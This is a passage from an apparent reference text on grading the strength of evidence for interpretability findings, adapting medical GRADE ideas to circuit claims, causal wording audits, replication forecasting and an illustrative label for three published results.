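The grade also depends on what reviewers are grading. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ask them to choose whether to rate their certainty that an effect exists or that it is large enough to matter. For example, trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. Reviewers who ask only whether the drugs save lives don't lower the grade for imprecision, because the interval excludes zero. Reviewers who ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 do lower it, because the true number could be 6.

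Guyatt and colleagues also recommend caution about very large effects from small samples, since such early results often fail to replicate. If a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than about 40%, reviewers check whether the studies had enough patients to detect a cut of 20% to 25%. If not, they consider lowering the grade even when the confidence interval looks fine.

This rule guards against the winner's curse, and it would also work for steering. Suppose a team with 40 prompts per condition sees flattery rise from 20% to 44%. The interval for the increase runs from about 4 to 44 points, so the effect is significant. But detecting a rise of a quarter, from 20% to 25%, takes about 1,090 prompts per condition, so a reviewer who followed the rule would consider lowering the grade.

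### Letter grades for circuits

Lan and colleagues sketch a scheme for grading claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. The scheme uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An auditor enters what the researchers measured: which connections are in the circuit, whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, how large it is, and how much performance drops without each connection. Weighted rules link these measurements to things nobody can observe directly, such as how necessary each connection is. One rule might be that if removing a connection hurts performance, the connection is necessary. The software calculates how badly a set of values breaks each rule:

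violation = max(0, truth of the "if" part − truth of the "then" part)

For instance, if removing a connection lowers performance by 0.8 on a normalised scale, a necessity of 0.5 breaks the rule by 0.3. The software looks for the values that make the weighted total of the violations as small as possible. One of these values is the circuit's minimality, which is converted to a letter from A to E using cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60.

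The scheme makes the reasoning explicit, so a critic can change a rule and recompute the grade. But an A would show only that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Two circuits could both get an A while giving different explanations of the same behaviour. The inputs also omit the number of prompts, so the software would treat a noisy measurement like a precise one. Connections included in a circuit because they scored well by chance would look necessary if the auditor reused the same prompts.

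Lan and colleagues also built a simpler tool, in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. An example explanation passes eight and fails two, because it doesn't report whether the circuit is stable across random seeds or whether the researchers broke ties arbitrarily when removing connections. Without that information, the circuit could be one of several equally good ones, so a score of eight out of ten would be too reassuring.

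### Matching claims to causal evidence

A different approach is to check whether the method behind a claim supports its wording. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, do this with computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence, where evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

| Level | Question about flattery | Typical method | Wording at this level |
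|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do the activations predict flattery? | Probe | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model flatters? | Steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Would this particular reply have been different with other activations? | Test of whether a component is necessary | "encodes", "controls", "the circuit" |

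The third level also includes claims that a mechanism is the only one. This level is hard to reach in medicine, because nobody can treat a patient and also see what would have happened without treatment. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can rerun the same prompt with different activations, but Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such a rerun gives a true counterfactual.

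To see how well the wording in papers matches the methods, they collected 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper and gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording, with some human checking. A claim's gap is its wording level minus its method level, or zero if the wording is no stronger than the method. For example, the gap is two if a team trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" flattery, and one if a team steers a model and writes that a direction "controls" flattery.

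Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% interval from 44% to 63%. Most gaps were one level, and 12.4% of all claims had a gap of two. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

The rate depends heavily on how one reads a few common words, such as "encodes". The audit puts that word at the third level, but a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. When the researchers excused claims whose only problem was a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. When they had seven language models recode every claim with the same instructions, the models' rates ranged from 34% to 66%.

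Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could take a sentence to mean, and coded "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding was strongly worded, but several groups had independently replicated its findings. A wording gap is therefore a reason to restate a claim more carefully, but only very weak evidence that the effect would shrink.

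### Whether labels predict what happens later

A label is useful only if highly graded findings hold up more often than others. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this for a version of GRADE. They chose medical topics whose evidence had eventually received a high grade. Pairs of researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence on those topics, most of which were still incomplete, and the team checked whether each estimate stayed stable as new studies came in.

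The grades predicted stability less well than expected. Experts had expected at least 86% of highly graded estimates to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. Of the estimates with the lowest grade, 54% stayed stable by the strictest definition, though the experts had expected at most 33%. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable estimate, the stable one would have the better grade only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

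These figures may make the system look somewhat worse than it is. Only 17 bodies of evidence had a high grade, and with so few, the observed rate could easily be 71% by chance even if the true rate were 86%. The low grades may also look too strict because every topic in the study eventually produced strong evidence, and a typical poorly supported claim might hold up less often. Moderate grades performed about as expected. Still, the study gives little reason to assume, without testing, that a new labelling system for interpretability would work.

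Forecasts of replication are more encouraging. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers had bet on whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The betting markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, so always predicting the same outcome would have worked about half the time. A survey of the participants did nearly as well as the markets.

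Researchers can therefore often tell which findings in their own field are fragile. They probably rely partly on information that anyone could put in a label, such as the original P value, which also predicted success in the Open Science Collaboration's replications. Nobody seems to have run a similar test of researchers' forecasts in interpretability, which has too few direct replications to score them.

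### Objections to labels

Raters may disagree so much that a label mostly reflects who wrote it. In the audit of wording, the seven language models also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and their agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

That number is a weaker objection than it seems, because the models were rating confidence in their own coding, not in the papers' findings. They also gave mostly fours and fives, and alpha can be low when ratings barely vary, even if the raters nearly agree. Their agreement on the wording of claims is more relevant, and alpha there was 0.56, just short of the 0.6 standard Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Raters in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues also reached only moderate agreement. A label should therefore come from at least two raters, and readers should see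 both grades when the raters differ.

A more serious problem is false rigour, which Lan and colleagues themselves warn about. They describe an imaginary audit of a study on a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main graphs on new data and find the prompts and baselines sound. But the study measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with the alternative, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The study's average score across all the checks would still have been high, so one fatal problem should be enough to give a low grade.

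People also tend to repeat grades without the reasons for them. A journalist or a policy team may repeat "high confidence" and leave out that it applies to one small model. GRADE requires reviewers to document the reason for every judgement, but a reader can still copy the grade alone. Putting the limits inside the label helps, as in "high, in GPT-2 small". The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has a field where authors write what a claim applies to "and not beyond". For the refusal feature that Lee and colleagues describe, the entry would be "chat-formatted text".

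Authors who grade their own work have an obvious reason to be generous. The winner's curse can mislead even honest authors. An independent second rater would help. Authors could also state the probability that a repeat on fresh prompts will find at least half of the reported effect, and someone could score them later:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

An author's score is the squared difference between the stated chance that a repeat will succeed and the outcome, which is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 60%, an author who says 90% will score 0.33 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.24, so authors get the best expected score by stating the chance they believe.

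Scoring the labels takes many replications, though. It would take about 30 replications of findings labelled "90%" to show reliably that their true success rate was only 70%. The replicators would also have to choose the findings at random rather than picking ones that looked suspicious.

### A label for three findings

The label below is an illustration made for this reference, not an established scheme. It uses GRADE's four levels. Each field starts at high, except the cause field, which starts at low if nobody has intervened on the model. A serious problem lowers the grade by one level and a very serious one by two.

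| Field | Roles differ mainly in how assistant-like they are | Claude Opus 4.1 detects and names about 20% of injected concepts | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | High: 275 roles, and a clear pattern in three models | Moderate: no false reports in 100 trials, but steering made another model agree to other false statements | Moderate: a large effect, but from only 25 poems |
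| Size | High: correlations above 0.92 between those models | Low: the interval runs from 11% to 33%, and the figure comes from the best setting | Moderate: 70%, with an interval from about 50% to 84% |
| Cause | Moderate: steering works, but researchers tested a related direction instead of this one | Low: steering may simply make the model more likely to mention the concept | Low: only one poem shows that the position matters |
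| Reach | Low: three models out of four, all tested by one team | Very low: the rate is lower in other models, and studies count successes differently | Low: some evidence of planning in other models, but no line-break effect in the small ones |

Another rater could reasonably set several of these grades one level higher or lower. The reasons for the grades matter more because they show what to test next. For example, trying other positions in all 25 poems could raise the grade for the cause of the rhyme result, though only Anthropic can run that test on the original model.

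The grades also depend on how broad the claim is. The introspection result gets "very low" for reach because the claim includes a rate of 20%. For the weaker claim that some language models can detect an injection, "moderate" would be fairer, since that result has held up in several model families. Labels like this one would give authors a reason to state the claim that their evidence supports best.

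The size field should include a number as well as a grade. For a noisy result selected because it was large, the field could also give the shrunken estimate and the prior used to calculate it. A reader planning a follow-up study could then choose a sample size large enough to detect the smaller effect.

The first finding would be the easiest to upgrade. If the same pattern appeared in five more models from different families, it would have held in eight of nine. The lower limit of the 95% interval would rise from 19% to 52%, just enough to support a claim about most similar models.
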